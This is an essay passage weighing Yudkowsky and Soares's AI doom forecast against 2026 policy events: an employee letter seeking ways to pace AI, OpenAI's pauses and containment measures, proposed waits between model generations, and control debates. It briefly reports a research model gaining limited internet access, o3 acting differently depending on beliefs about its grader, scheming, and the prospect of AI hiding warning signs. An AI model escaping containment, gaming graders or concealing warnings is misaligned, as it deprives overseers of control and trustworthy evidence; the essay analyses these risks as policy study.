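In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, but didn't ask anyone to use it yet. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) therefore goes further than the letter, and Stan (2026) describes the request more exactly in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

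OpenAI then paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described its changes. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also make an evidence-based argument for safety. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release.

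A company in a fierce race halted its most valuable work over a limited breach, without waiting for a disaster, which is a better outcome than Yudkowsky forecast. He could reply that the pause lasted eleven days, and that better containment addresses what the model did rather than why it did it. A harder test would be a fault that nobody knows how to fix, found while a competitor is close behind. A pause would then have no natural end, and the company would have to choose between losing its lead and explaining the problem away.

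OpenAI imposed these limits on itself and could lift them. Laws already in force require less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law limits how capable an AI may be or how fast a company may improve it.

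### A fixed wait between generations

Proposals for such limits multiplied in the autumn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

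The wait could matter a great deal if AI research speeds itself up. Suppose the time needed to build each generation keeps halving from six months, like the doublings in Christiano's example, so that any number of generations would arrive within a year. With a wait of 60 to 90 days added to each, ten generations would take roughly two and a half to three and a half years, and every further generation would add at least another 60 to 90 days. The delay matters most for the later generations, when people would otherwise have only days to check each system. It works only if everyone who could build the next generation obeys it, including companies in other countries.

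David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies want rules that protect them from competitors. The worry is reasonable for compulsory assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than startups. It applies less to the wait, which would mostly hold back whoever is ahead.

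At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). They suggested gauging AI's ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. If the o3 results hold for other models, a limit based on perplexity could therefore slow AI progress while making models more reward-seeking.

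None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Yudkowsky underestimated how many powerful people in the industry would ask for a slowdown, but it is too early to judge his doubts about effective action.

### Stop early or check at each step

If we know that AI development will eventually prove fatal but not when, it makes sense to stop early. Suppose the fatal threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten generations of AI, and there is no warning beforehand. Building one more generation carries a 10% risk, and building five carries a 50% risk. By continuing, we would learn only that we had not yet reached the threshold. MIRI reasons roughly this way, which is why it campaigns for a worldwide halt now instead of after a clear warning.

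If the ending depends on the path, there is more to gain from proceeding carefully, because each generation of AI can reveal something about the next. Checks prevent a disaster only if a warning appears in time, somebody acts on it, and the action works. If each step has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, checks succeed 73% of the time, but at 50% each, they succeed only 12.5% of the time. Yudkowsky would give low figures for all three, since he expects the AI to hide warning signs, institutions to respond badly, and alignment to fail. Gradualists would give higher figures, but they can't justify them just by pointing out that progress is gradual.

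The checks themselves need work. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that Apollo Research has moved its main effort from testing models for scheming to studying how scheming arises, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Fermi could approach his threshold safely because he had a theory for interpreting his neutron counts. The growing gap in o3's behavior under different beliefs about its grader might become a similar measurement, but nobody yet knows how large a gap would be dangerous.

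The two recommendations also depend on how much harm a halt would do. Barnett wrote in 2024 that he was much more hesitant to shut everything down because he expects AI to be very good for people alive now. He would see a needless halt as a disaster, because cures and wealth would arrive too late. Someone who shares his view of the risk but cares less about delay could still support MIRI's halt.

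In practice, both sides need many of the same tools. A failed safety check achieves nothing unless somebody can stop the project, and a worldwide halt won't last unless governments can verify that others are obeying it. The employees' request would serve either purpose. But the two sides still disagree about when to stop. MIRI wants development to stop until someone shows how to continue safely, whereas most gradualists want it to continue until a check fails.

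### What "if anyone builds it" leaves open

An obvious objection to any confident forecast about AI is that people can choose otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for one such choice in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their forecast applies only if someone builds superintelligence, so they accept that the choice of whether to build it can change the ending.

Before anybody builds a superintelligence, people will decide how fast to go, what to reward in training, how to test the results and how much of the repair work to hand to AI. All those decisions can vary while the condition in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is still met. The alternative turns in the book's story can't show that every combination of decisions ends the same way. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares need technical evidence that care within present methods makes little difference, and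 the 2026 studies don't settle that question.

The word "anyone" suggests a better argument, that one careless builder may be enough to bring about the same ending, however well the rest behave. If ten projects could each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 90% chance of taking enough care, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. This is a strong reason to prefer rules that bind every project over relying on good conduct at a single company. It doesn't prove that the ending is fixed, because the outcome could also depend on who builds a superintelligence first. If a careful project did, its AI might help stop the careless ones.

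The phrase "anything remotely like current techniques" also leaves room for dispute. Suppose that in 2030 a company trains a superintelligence with reinforcement learning, after AI researchers have spent years removing faults from its predecessors, and everybody lives. Critics would say the forecast had failed. Defenders might say that the techniques were no longer remotely like those of 2025. They could prevent that dispute by saying now which changes would make a technique different enough. The repairs that Chen and colleagues tested adjust a network's weights through further training, so on any natural reading they belong to current techniques. If Yudkowsky and Soares agree, they are predicting that no amount of such repair will be enough, and steady progress on it should count at least slightly against their forecast. If they don't agree, the forecast covers fewer futures than its title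 suggests, and a laboratory that is betting on those repairs could accept it without changing its plans.
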